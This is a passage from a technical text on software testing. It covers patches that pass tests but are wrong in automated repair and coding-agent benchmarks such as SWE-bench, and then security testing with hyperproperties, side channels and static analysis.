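| Enough to cover the same branches as the full set | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
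| Enough to kill the same mutants as the full set | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Enough to reject the same wrong answers from other models | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| Full extended set | 764 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

Of the 20 wrong GPT-4 answers that had passed the original suite, tests chosen for branch coverage exposed only four, and tests chosen to detect mutants exposed nine. Tests chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes exposed 16, with only about four more tests per task than the original suite. This fits Hamlet and Taylor's conclusion from simulations in 1990 that dividing inputs into classes helps mainly when it concentrates tests where failures are likely.

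Later systems do this more deliberately and on harder problems. *CodeHacker* (2026) examines individual submissions to programming contests and generates inputs meant to break them, while *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests for patches to real projects. *AutoCode* (2025) generates tests for contest problems and measures how many wrong solutions the tests accept and how many correct ones they reject. It treats the contest's official verdicts as correct, so a test that exposes a wrong solution the contest had accepted is counted as rejecting a correct one.

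Official tests accept wrong programs often enough to matter. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, checked 20,375 C++ programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. Coding agents wrote new tests from each problem statement and one reference solution, without seeing the official tests or the programs being checked. Tests by OpenAI's Codex agent showed that 589 of the accepted programs were wrong, and tests by five agents together found 906, or 4.4%. The true number may be higher, because the agents may have missed some faults.

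Most of the effort went into confirming that these programs were wrong. The researchers took the expected output from eight accepted solutions and discarded inputs that broke the rules of the problem. For 125 of Codex's findings, a vote among a larger group of accepted programs showed that the expected output was wrong. Across the five agents, another 1,094 programs had failed only on invalid inputs.

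The official tests were still needed alongside the agents' tests. The official tests caught 1,136 programs that AtCoder had rejected and Codex's tests missed.

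## Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

A patch is plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. The difference between plausible and correct patches became a central concern in automated program repair in the 2010s, when researchers examined the patches their systems had counted as successes and found that most were wrong. Coding agents write much better patches than those systems did, but the best-known benchmarks still grade them by running tests.

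### GenProg's search for a passing patch

GenProg, an early repair system, needs only a faulty C program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. It finds the statements that run during the failing tests and makes many random edits there, since the fault is probably among them. Each edit deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program, assuming that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another. GenProg scores each edited program by the tests it passes, combines and alters some of the better ones, and repeats the process until a version passes every test or time runs out.

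GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. Qi, Long and colleagues reran the tests on the 414 patches behind this result, and only 110 passed (*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, 2015).

The others had passed because the test scripts were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and ignored its output. For the PHP language, a script written in PHP ran the tests, and GenProg ran that script on the patched copy of PHP. A patch that broke PHP badly enough could crash the script, and GenProg counted the crash as a pass.

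Even among the 110 plausible patches, only five were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 bugs. That figure slightly understates the success rate, because 36 of the 105 turned out to be deliberate changes to the programs rather than bugs. Of the 110 patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or returning early from a function. Often only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature was enough to make that test pass.

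Some of these deletions were dangerous. One libtiff bug was in a check against integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The check fired when it should not have, and no test covered the cases where it should fire. The patches removed the check, which reopened a known vulnerability that let attackers run their own code.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, makes a function return early, or deletes a statement. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. GenProg's more elaborate search therefore did no better than simply removing functionality.

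Better tests did not help GenProg produce correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran the system again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. Stricter tests can filter out bad patches, but the system still has to be able to write a good one.

### Overfitting to the tests

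A patch overfits when it works on the tests that guided its construction but fails on others. Smith, Barr and colleagues measured this in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* using 998 faulty programs that students had submitted in a first-year C course. Each of the six assignments had two test suites, one that the instructor had written from the assignment text and one that the researchers generated, mostly automatically, to cover every branch of a reference solution. The researchers gave a repair system one suite and scored its patches on the other.

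The median GenProg patch passed all the tests it was built on but only 75% of the held-out ones. The median was the same for TrpAutoRepair, a simpler system that tries single random edits. Both systems did better when given more of the instructor's tests and much worse when given the automatically generated suite, even though that suite covered every branch of the reference solution.

One assignment asked for the median of three numbers. A student's function worked in most cases but ended without returning an answer for (2, 0, 1). That was the only test in the generated suite whose first number was larger than its second. GenProg's patch returned the third number whenever the first was larger than the second. The patched function passed the whole suite, but it returned 8 instead of 6 for (6, 2, 8). The student's version had passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version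 passed five.

The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves, and they could resubmit as often as they liked. Their final versions also failed many held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between their patches and the machines'. So people, or at least beginners, also risk overfitting when they revise a program until it passes a fixed test suite. Experienced developers seem to do better. Qi and colleagues found that the human patches for GenProg's bugs were typically correct. Those developers had worked with the same weak tests, but they understood what the program was for and wanted it to work.

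### How far plausible patches outnumber correct ones

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined two later systems, SPR and Prophet, which can also add new conditions to a program. They tried 16 settings on each of the 69 real bugs from GenProg's benchmark, varying how many places a system could edit and what kinds of edit it could make. For 45 of the bugs, no setting allowed a correct patch, and for 15 of the other 24, no setting allowed more than one.

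Among the patches that the systems could try in 12 hours, there were typically hundreds of plausible patches for each correct one, and sometimes a thousand. The ratio for PHP was only in the tens. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP's test suite, which is more than ten times the size of any other in the benchmark. By Bayes' rule, when correct patches are this rare among the candidates, passing the tests is very weak evidence that a patch is correct.

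Allowing more kinds of edit added correct patches for more bugs to the search space, but the systems often found fewer correct patches. The extra candidates took time to test, and many were wrong patches that passed the tests before the system reached the correct one.

Prophet still did well because, besides running the tests, it had learned from past human fixes what good patches tend to look like, and it tried the most promising candidates first. In its standard setting, correct patches existed for 19 bugs, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass the tests was correct.

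Language models take this much further because they have learned from enormous amounts of human code. Far more of an agent's candidates are correct before any test runs, so passing the tests is stronger evidence of correctness than it was for GenProg. But the wrong candidates are also harder to catch, as GPT-4's were on HumanEval.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that a developer resolved with a pull request. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. It does not see the developer's fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests that came with it. The grader applies the agent's patch and runs tests from the original pull request. The tests for the issue must pass, and others that passed before must still pass.

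The developer wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, so they may not distinguish every correct fix from every wrong one. The grader also skips any of the project's test files that the original pull request did not modify, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). Wu and colleagues report that the study ran all the developers' tests on 877 patches that had passed the benchmark, and 68 of the patches failed.

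The same study introduced PatchDiff, which generates tests that expose differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the gold patch. It flagged 260 of the 877 patches, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. As in other differential testing, a difference alone does not show that the patch is wrong.

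### Two stages of stricter tests

*SWE-ABS* strengthens the benchmark's tests in two stages, with GPT-5 doing most of the writing. The first stage adds tests for code that the existing tests never reach. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests, then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the gold patch. A separate program traces which nearby lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

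The second stage deals with code that the tests run but do not check properly. The model writes altered versions of the gold patch that are meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the gold patch. If a wrong version passes the new tests, the system writes another test to reject it. If the tests reject an equivalent version, the system loosens them. This is a form of mutation testing that uses more realistic mistakes than swapping < for ≤.

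The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents, or about 20%. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% of tasks solved (394) to 62.2% (311), and from first place to fifth. Targeting plausible mistakes, the second stage, helped more than covering more lines. The first batch of generated tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 tasks. Covering more lines raised this to 198, and targeting plausible mistakes raised it to 251.

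The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches. They classed 47 as having wrong logic and 35 as incomplete fixes, while most of the rest mishandled types or boundary cases. One of the clearest examples is from Sphinx, which generates documentation from Python code. An agent had to correct how Sphinx prints expressions such as `A[1, 2]`, and its patch dropped the parentheses around the contents of the square brackets. As a result, the patched program prints the valid expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is invalid Python. The original tests had no case with empty parentheses.

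SWE-ABS finds wrong patches cheaply, at about $2.50 per task, but it needs the gold patch at nearly every step. That works for auditing a benchmark, where the gold patches are known. A team reviewing a patch for a new issue doesn't have one.

### Tests that reject good patches

The stricter tests can also reject correct code. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The gold patch displayed the data safely and also shortened it to 42 characters. The issue didn't require that limit, and the function the developer used allows 240 characters by default. One of the new tests still required the output to be at most 42 characters, so it would reject a fix that displayed the same data in full.

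The researchers read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found problems of this kind in 53. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as Wu and colleagues note, it is the share of tasks with such problems, not the share of correct patches the tests would reject.

The researchers revised or removed the offending tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Even so, the 53 tasks, about a tenth of the total, account for 501 of the rejections, or nearly a quarter. Agents may have done badly on these tasks, but some of the revised tests may still be too strict. Excluding the 53 tasks gives a more cautious estimate of 1,683 rejections, or about 15% of all the passing patches.

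### A patch for Django's "Save as new" button

One of the patches that SWE-ABS counts as wrong shows how hard this judgement can be. Django, a framework for building websites, includes an admin site where staff can edit records. An optional "Save as new" button saves a copy of the current record as a new one. Staff can have separate permissions to view, add or change records, but Django showed the button to people who could change records even if they had no permission to add them.

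In the Django issue *"show_save_as_new" in admin can add without this permission*, a user reported that the admin's "save as new" option let people add objects without add permission. The user suggested checking for add permission as well as change permission. Django's developers instead replaced the change permission check with an add permission check. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet required both permissions, as the user had suggested.

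| Permissions | Before the fix | User's suggestion | Agent's patch | Gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View and change | Button shown | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| View, add and change | Button shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| View and add | Button hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |

The agent's patch passed because the original tests never checked whether the button appeared for a user who could add records but not change them. SWE-ABS added a test for this case, which the patch fails, and classed the patch as a logical error.

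The gold patch is the better design, because saving a copy creates a new record and leaves the old one unchanged. But the agent's patch fixes the problem the user reported, in the way they proposed. It is acceptable if the specification is the report the agent received, rather than what Django's developers eventually decided, which would make it wrong. In an ordinary code review, a maintainer could have settled this with one comment.

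### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor with longer tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had recommended it after concluding that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress well, partly because models had been exposed to its contents. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited the new benchmark in 2026 and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter looked at the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five experienced engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated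 that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and stopped recommending it.

Most of the faults would make the benchmark reject good work. Some tests required implementation details that weren't in the instructions. Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass were the engineers' most common complaint for only 9.4% of the benchmark.

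SWE-ABS suggests that weak tests are much more common than that. Its stricter tests rejected at least one passing patch on 97 of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The two figures measure different things, since SWE-ABS counted a task if even one patch failed and sampled only tasks that some agent had passed. But OpenAI's method may also miss weak tests, because a wrong patch that passes looks like any other success, whereas an undeserved failure is easy to notice. Neither reviewers nor investigating agents examined the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

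If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%. The top score of 80.3% therefore includes passes on broken tasks, equal to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests can explain some of these passes. To pass a test that checks a detail the task doesn't state, a model needs a good guess or some knowledge of the published fix.

Writing tests that accept correct code and reject wrong code is difficult even when that is the whole assignment. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, which checks model-written tests against large pools of patches for 619 tasks. The tests from the best model setup distinguished the original bug from the official fix on 59% of tasks, but they also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong on only 9% of tasks. This second standard is demanding, and the labels come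 from the benchmarks' own imperfect tests, but it is close to what people assume when they judge code correct because it passes its tests.

### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers decide which patches to accept, and they care about more than tests can measure. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares maintainers' decisions with the results of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR asked the maintainers to review them as they would any pull request, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

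The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers often disagree about patches. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues describe, five professional developers judged each of 189 repair patches, and all five agreed on just 118.

METR treated the 68% as the highest score anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the automated grader.

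The direction of this result is clear, but its size is less certain. METR's margin of error leaves out the sampling error in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches and could easily be off by 13 points either way. That alone would put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as strict with agents' patches as with human ones, but they may have recognised some of the human patches, which had been part of their projects for years.

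Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not properly solve the problem, broke other code, or were poor in quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two problems mean that the tests had accepted code that did not work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

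METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises the patch after getting comments, and METR expects better instructions to fix many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the project's usual automated checks. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so today's models may do better.

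The grader seldom rejected valid patches in this sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. Such errors were less common here than OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, perhaps because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes.

### Grading patches on whether they are fit to merge

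FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, judges patches by the maintainers' standard. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and defined what makes a patch acceptable in them. The criteria include the patch's correctness and style, the quality of its tests, and whether it avoids unrelated changes. The grading combines hidden tests with a list of criteria written by a maintainer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

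FrontierCode's grade is still an estimate of what a maintainer would decide, and a list of criteria, like a test, can be too loose or too strict. Cognition acknowledges that this grading is subjective and looks for cases where its criteria fail before using them. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. A benchmark can reuse that work for every model it grades, but a team judging a single patch would usually do better to spend the time reading the code.

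## Why security properties are hard to test

A test for a new feature checks that the program does something. Security requirements mostly concern what the program must not do, such as show one customer's invoices to another. These requirements must hold for every input, and attackers look for the inputs that developers forgot. Some security requirements concern how different runs relate to each other, so a tester can't tell from a single run whether the program meets them.

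### Requirements about what must not happen

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, someone must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. A positive requirement, such as letting visitors open report.txt, involves a few inputs known in advance, and users complain when it fails.

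Users seldom notice when a program allows too much, because they rarely try to get in improperly during normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommended inspecting protection code line by line and keeping it small enough to make this practical. They also recommended that systems refuse access unless a rule permits it. If a programmer then forgets a rule, a legitimate user gets an error and reports it. If the system instead allows everything that no rule forbids, a forgotten rule causes no visible problem until someone exploits the gap.

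### An attacker chooses the input

Let q(x) be the probability that an ordinary user sends input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Random tests estimate the average failure rate, which is the sum of q(x)f(x) over all inputs. An attacker can ignore q and send an input for which f(x) = 1, so the program fails as often as the attacker likes. Lowering the average failure rate gives no protection against an attacker who can still find one such input.

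The rarity of bad inputs protects a system only if it makes them hard to find. A system with a random 128-bit key will admit anyone who guesses the key, and engineers accept this because attackers have no practical way to find it. The paths that defeat the /safedir function are also rare, but an attacker can easily write one.

In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham contrast Murphy's computer, which is ordinarily unreliable, with Satan's, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. A network under an attacker's control behaves like Satan's computer. In one of their examples, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to work overnight while its main computers were busy, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card. A criminal changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. The machines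 checked the PIN against the encrypted copy on the card, but nothing tied that copy to the account number. Tests with genuine cards would have missed the flaw, because the machines would have accepted the right PIN and rejected a wrong one.

Even very small designs can hide such flaws for years. In 1978 Needham and Schroeder published a protocol of three messages in which two people, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Each sends the other a random number that only the intended recipient can decrypt, and the recipient proves their identity by returning it. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack that works when Alice starts a session with a dishonest third person, Charlie:

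1. Charlie decrypts Alice's opening message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on, so Bob thinks that Alice is contacting him.
2. Bob replies with a random number that only Alice can decrypt. Charlie cannot read this reply, so he forwards it to Alice.
3. Alice assumes that the number came from Charlie, decrypts it and returns it to him.
4. Charlie sends the number to Bob, who now believes that he is talking to Alice.

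The protocol works whenever both parties are honest, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the flaw. The flaw took 17 years to find, and adding the parties' names to the messages fixed it.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists describe a program's run by its trace, the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the program passes through. If the program stops, they repeat its last state forever so that every trace is infinite. A property P is the set of traces that a requirement permits. If T is the set of all traces a program can produce, the program satisfies P when T ⊆ P, that is, when every run is acceptable on its own.

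Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of property in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give formal definitions:

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P.

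The rule that the server never opens a file outside /safedir is a safety property. Once the server opens /etc/passwd, nothing it does later can undo the violation, so a single finite run in which this happens proves that the program is faulty.

No finite run can prove that a program violates a liveness property. If the requirement is that every request eventually gets an answer, a tester who has waited an hour cannot rule out an answer in the next minute. In practice, testers set a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property. "Every request gets an answer within 30 seconds" is a safety property because it is violated by a specific bad event, which is that 30 seconds pass without an answer.

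Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement that a program finish with the right answer combines never finishing with a wrong answer (safety) and eventually finishing (liveness). Given a property P, let S contain every trace whose finite beginnings can all be extended to traces in P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain P and every trace outside S. The traces in both S and L are exactly those in P, so it remains to show that L is a liveness property. If a finite beginning can be extended to a trace in P, that trace is also in L. If it can't, all its extensions are outside S and therefore in L.

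### Requirements that no single run can violate

Clarkson and Schneider point out in *Hyperproperties* (2009) that some important security requirements are not properties in this sense. One of their examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. A run with a five-second delay doesn't break this limit if enough other runs are fast.

A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Each of those sets is the complete behaviour of one acceptable program, so a program with trace set T satisfies a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H. Every ordinary property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

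*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, the best-known hyperproperty in security. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's commands have no effect on what the second group sees. Formally, for every sequence of commands, the second group must see the same thing as it would if the first group's commands were deleted.

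For a program that takes a public input l and a secret input h, noninterference means that

out(l, h₁) = out(l, h₂) for every l, h₁ and h₂,

where out is the output that the public can see. Two runs with the same public input must have the same public output, whatever the secrets are.

No ordinary property P can express this requirement. Suppose the secret is one bit. A program that always prints 0 reveals nothing, so P must contain both of its traces, "secret 0, prints 0" and "secret 1, prints 0". A program that always prints 1 also reveals nothing, so P must contain "secret 0, prints 1" and "secret 1, prints 1". But a program that prints the secret has only the traces "secret 0, prints 0" and "secret 1, prints 1". Both are in P, so the program satisfies P even though it reveals the secret.

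### A password check that leaks through its running time

This function compares a visitor's guess with a stored password:

```python
def matches(guess, password):
    if len(guess) != len(password):
        return False
    for i in range(len(password)):
        if guess[i] != password[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

The program returns the right answer for every guess and every password, but it stops at the first wrong character, so it takes longer when the guess begins correctly. *Hyperfuzzing* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2023) uses nearly the same program to explain side channels, which reveal information through something other than a program's output, such as its running time or power consumption.

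| Guess | Password | Answer | Characters compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| maple | tiger | False | 1 |
| maple | mango | False | 3 |

Each run is correct by itself, but together they show that the running time depends on the password, which lets an attacker find the password one letter at a time. There are 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, possible passwords of five lowercase letters, but an attacker who can measure the time needs at most 130 different guesses. The attacker tries up to 26 first letters, keeps the one that takes longest, and then does the same for the next letter. The last letter is confirmed when the program accepts the password. The attacker may have to repeat each guess many times to average out random delays.

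Strict noninterference would forbid any password check, because even answering "False" to the guess "maple" reveals that the password is not "maple". The requirement therefore has to allow this intended disclosure. It could require that two runs with the same guess and the same answer take the same time. The function's first two lines also reveal the password's length, and the specification has to state whether that is acceptable.

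The usual fix is to compare every character, remember whether any differed, and return the answer only at the end. The fixed function gives the same answers as the original on all inputs, so both versions would pass even if a tester ran every possible input and checked every answer correctly.

A tester could instead require every run with two five-letter words to compare exactly five characters. This is a safety property, so a single run can violate it, as the first run in the table does. The rule is stricter than necessary, because a function that always compared six characters would leak no more than one that always compared five. Replacing a hyperproperty with a stricter rule about single runs makes testing easier but causes some false alarms.

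### Testing pairs of runs

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if at most k finite traces are enough to prove any violation. Ordinary safety properties are 1-safety. Noninterference is 2-safety for programs that always finish and give the same output for the same input. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023), which presents a method for proving and disproving hyperproperties, gives examples that need more runs. One is transitivity, which requires that if a sorting program's comparison function puts a before b and b before c, it also puts a before c. Proving a violation takes three runs.

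Self-composition turns such a requirement into an ordinary test by combining several copies of the program into one. Each copy has its own variables, and an assertion at the end compares the results. For the password check, suppose `run_and_count` calls `matches` and also counts the characters it compares:

```python
def check_pair(guess, password1, password2):
    answer1, count1 = run_and_count(guess, password1)
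    answer2, count2 = run_and_count(guess, password2)
    if answer1 == answer2:
        assert count1 == count2
```

One call with "maple", "tiger" and "mango" makes the assertion fail. Once someone has thought of comparing runs, a fuzzer could find this leak almost immediately, since the counts differ for about 7% of random combinations of three five-letter strings. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the construction works for any k, so every k-safety hyperproperty of a program is equivalent to a safety property of k copies of it.

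Blackwell and colleagues built LeakFuzzer, which applies the same idea to C and C++ programs. It generates inputs like an ordinary fuzzer, but looks for pairs that differ only in their secret part and produce different public outputs. They tested it on ten programs with known leaks, seven of them from publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, ranging from 82 to 905,264 lines of code. Each tool that involved randomness ran 20 times for up to 24 hours.

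LeakFuzzer found the leak in all ten programs, though not in every run. AFL++, the fuzzer it extends, found leaks in three programs when combined with either of two sanitizers. CBMC, a tool that searches systematically for violations up to a fixed depth, found leaks in two. The comparison favours LeakFuzzer somewhat because its developers chose the programs to represent the kind of fault it looks for. LeakFuzzer needs someone to label which data is secret, and it compares only outputs, so it would miss the timing leak in `matches`.

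Other fuzzers look for timing leaks. DifFuzz runs a Java program twice, with a different secret each time, and counts the instructions in each run. For C and C++ programs, ct-fuzz checks whether both runs take the same path through the code and models how they use the processor's cache. Blackwell and colleagues caution that these methods only estimate differences in running time, which can vary considerably between machines.

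### Requirements beyond any fixed number of runs

Paired runs work less well when a program makes random choices. Suppose a program flips a fair coin and prints its secret bit if the coin lands heads, or the opposite bit if it lands tails. It prints 0 half the time whatever the secret is, so the output reveals nothing about the secret. But two runs with different secrets will often print different bits, and a paired test will then wrongly report a leak.

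Generalized noninterference allows for this. Clarkson and Schneider's version requires that for any two possible runs, there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second, so an observer can never rule out a secret. But a tester who hasn't seen the third run cannot conclude that it is impossible. The requirement is therefore not k-safety for any k, as *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) notes.

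Generalized noninterference can also be too weak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may print 0, 1 or its secret bit. The program meets the requirement because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. But if it chooses among the three options with equal probability, it prints the secret bit two-thirds of the time, so an attacker who can run it repeatedly will soon learn the secret. Clarkson and Schneider use the example to show that removing behaviour can break such a requirement. If a developer removes the first two options, the program always prints the secret. With an ordinary property, removing possible runs can never make an acceptable program unacceptable.

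Testing a limit on how much a program may reveal can require many runs. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) proves that, by one measure, a limit of q bits is a k-safety property with k = 2^q + 1 when q is a whole number, so that many runs are enough to show any violation. A limit of zero bits needs two runs, as noninterference does, but a limit of ten bits may need 1,025. By another measure, based on Shannon entropy, no fixed number is enough. Nor can any finite set of runs show that a program breaks a limit on mean response time over all runs, because further fast runs could always bring the average down.

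In *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider describes an extended form of self-composition that covers a larger class of hyperproperties, including the security conditions he and his colleagues have encountered. It applies to high-level descriptions of a design in a mathematical language, so a team with only the finished code would first have to write one. *Formalization of security* (2026) finds that relatively few computer-checked security proofs deal with hyperproperties, despite their importance.

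### How many real vulnerabilities need more than one run

It is possible to overstate how much hyperproperties matter in practice, because a single run can demonstrate most common vulnerabilities. MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses draws on 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* gives the top five:

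1. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser.
2. SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command.
3. Cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another.
4. Missing authorization, in which the program does not check whether a user may do something.
5. Out-of-bounds writes, in which the program writes outside the memory it set aside.

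All five are typically safety violations, which is strong evidence that ordinary security tests and fuzzers can address much of the problem. The ranking is weaker evidence of how common leaks are, because MITRE ranks weaknesses by the number and severity of the recorded vulnerabilities they caused. A weakness that few people test for will produce few records, and Blackwell and colleagues observe that testers rarely consider information leakage explicitly.

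Even a fault that one run can demonstrate may stay hidden for a long time. The flaw in Needham and Schroeder's protocol was a safety violation, since a single recorded attack proves it. So was Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read servers' memory, which could include passwords and keys. Blackwell and colleagues note that a fuzzer with a sanitizer can detect this kind of error automatically. OpenSSL had automated tests, but the bug went undetected for more than two years.

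### What a test needs for each kind of vulnerability

Vulnerabilities differ in whether the difficult part of testing is finding the input or recognising the failure.

| Vulnerability | Input | Sign of failure | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | Often malformed or unusually long data | A crash or a sanitizer report | One |
| Injection | Text that contains commands | The program treats the text as a command | One |
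| Missing authorization | An ordinary request from the wrong user | The program grants a request that the access rules forbid | One |
| Leak of memory contents | Often malformed data | A sanitizer report, or output that changes with the secret | One with a sanitizer, otherwise usually two |
| Leak through output or timing | The same public input with different secrets | A difference that an attacker can observe | Usually two or more |

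Memory corruption suits fuzzing best because it has an implicit oracle. The difficulty is finding an input that reaches the faulty code and triggers the fault.

Testing for injection requires a more specific check. Suppose a program searches for a customer by placing a visitor's text between the quotation marks in `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ''`. If the visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every row, and the program returns the whole customer list without crashing. A tester who knows about injection can supply this text and check that the search finds nobody, since no customer has that name.

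Exploiting a missing authorization check usually takes only ordinary input. In an example from Saltzer and Schroeder, an airline lets boarding agents print the passenger list for their flights but may not want reservation agents to do so. A test can send the same request as each kind of employee, but whether the program should allow it depends on the airline's policy. Five roles and 200 operations make 1,000 combinations. A program could try them all in minutes, but someone first has to decide which ones to allow.

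Information leaks have two main sources, according to *HyperGI* (2021), which presents a tool for finding and repairing them. A program may expose the contents of its memory, as OpenSSL did, or its behaviour may depend on a secret, as in `matches`. A sanitizer can often detect the first kind from a single illegal read. In the second kind, every memory access may be legal, so the tester has to label the secret data and decide what an attacker can observe. If an attacker can measure running time or power consumption, a paired test that compares only the printed output will miss leaks through either.

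## Static analysis: soundness, completeness and false alarms

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, so it can reach conclusions about every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tries. Simple tools look for suspicious patterns in the source text. More complex ones determine which values a variable could hold, or where outside data could end up. A computer can analyze millions of lines overnight, but a person then has to read the warnings, and many of them are false alarms.

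### Soundness and completeness

A bug-finding tool is sound if it reports every violation of the kind it looks for, and complete if everything it reports is a real violation. When a sound tool reports nothing, the program has no such violation. Type checking, in a language whose rules have no loopholes, is a sound analysis that many programmers use every day.

Some authors swap "sound" and "complete". Smaragdakis (2016) notes that a tool that runs the program is typically called "sound" if it warns only of real bugs. Which word applies also depends on what the analysis is for. Suppose a tool wrongly concludes that a piece of code can never run. Meyer explains in *Soundness and Completeness* that if the tool is meant to warn programmers about useless code, it is incomplete, because it has raised a false alarm. If a compiler deletes the code based on the same conclusion, the analysis is unsound,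 because the program needs that code.

### Rice's theorem

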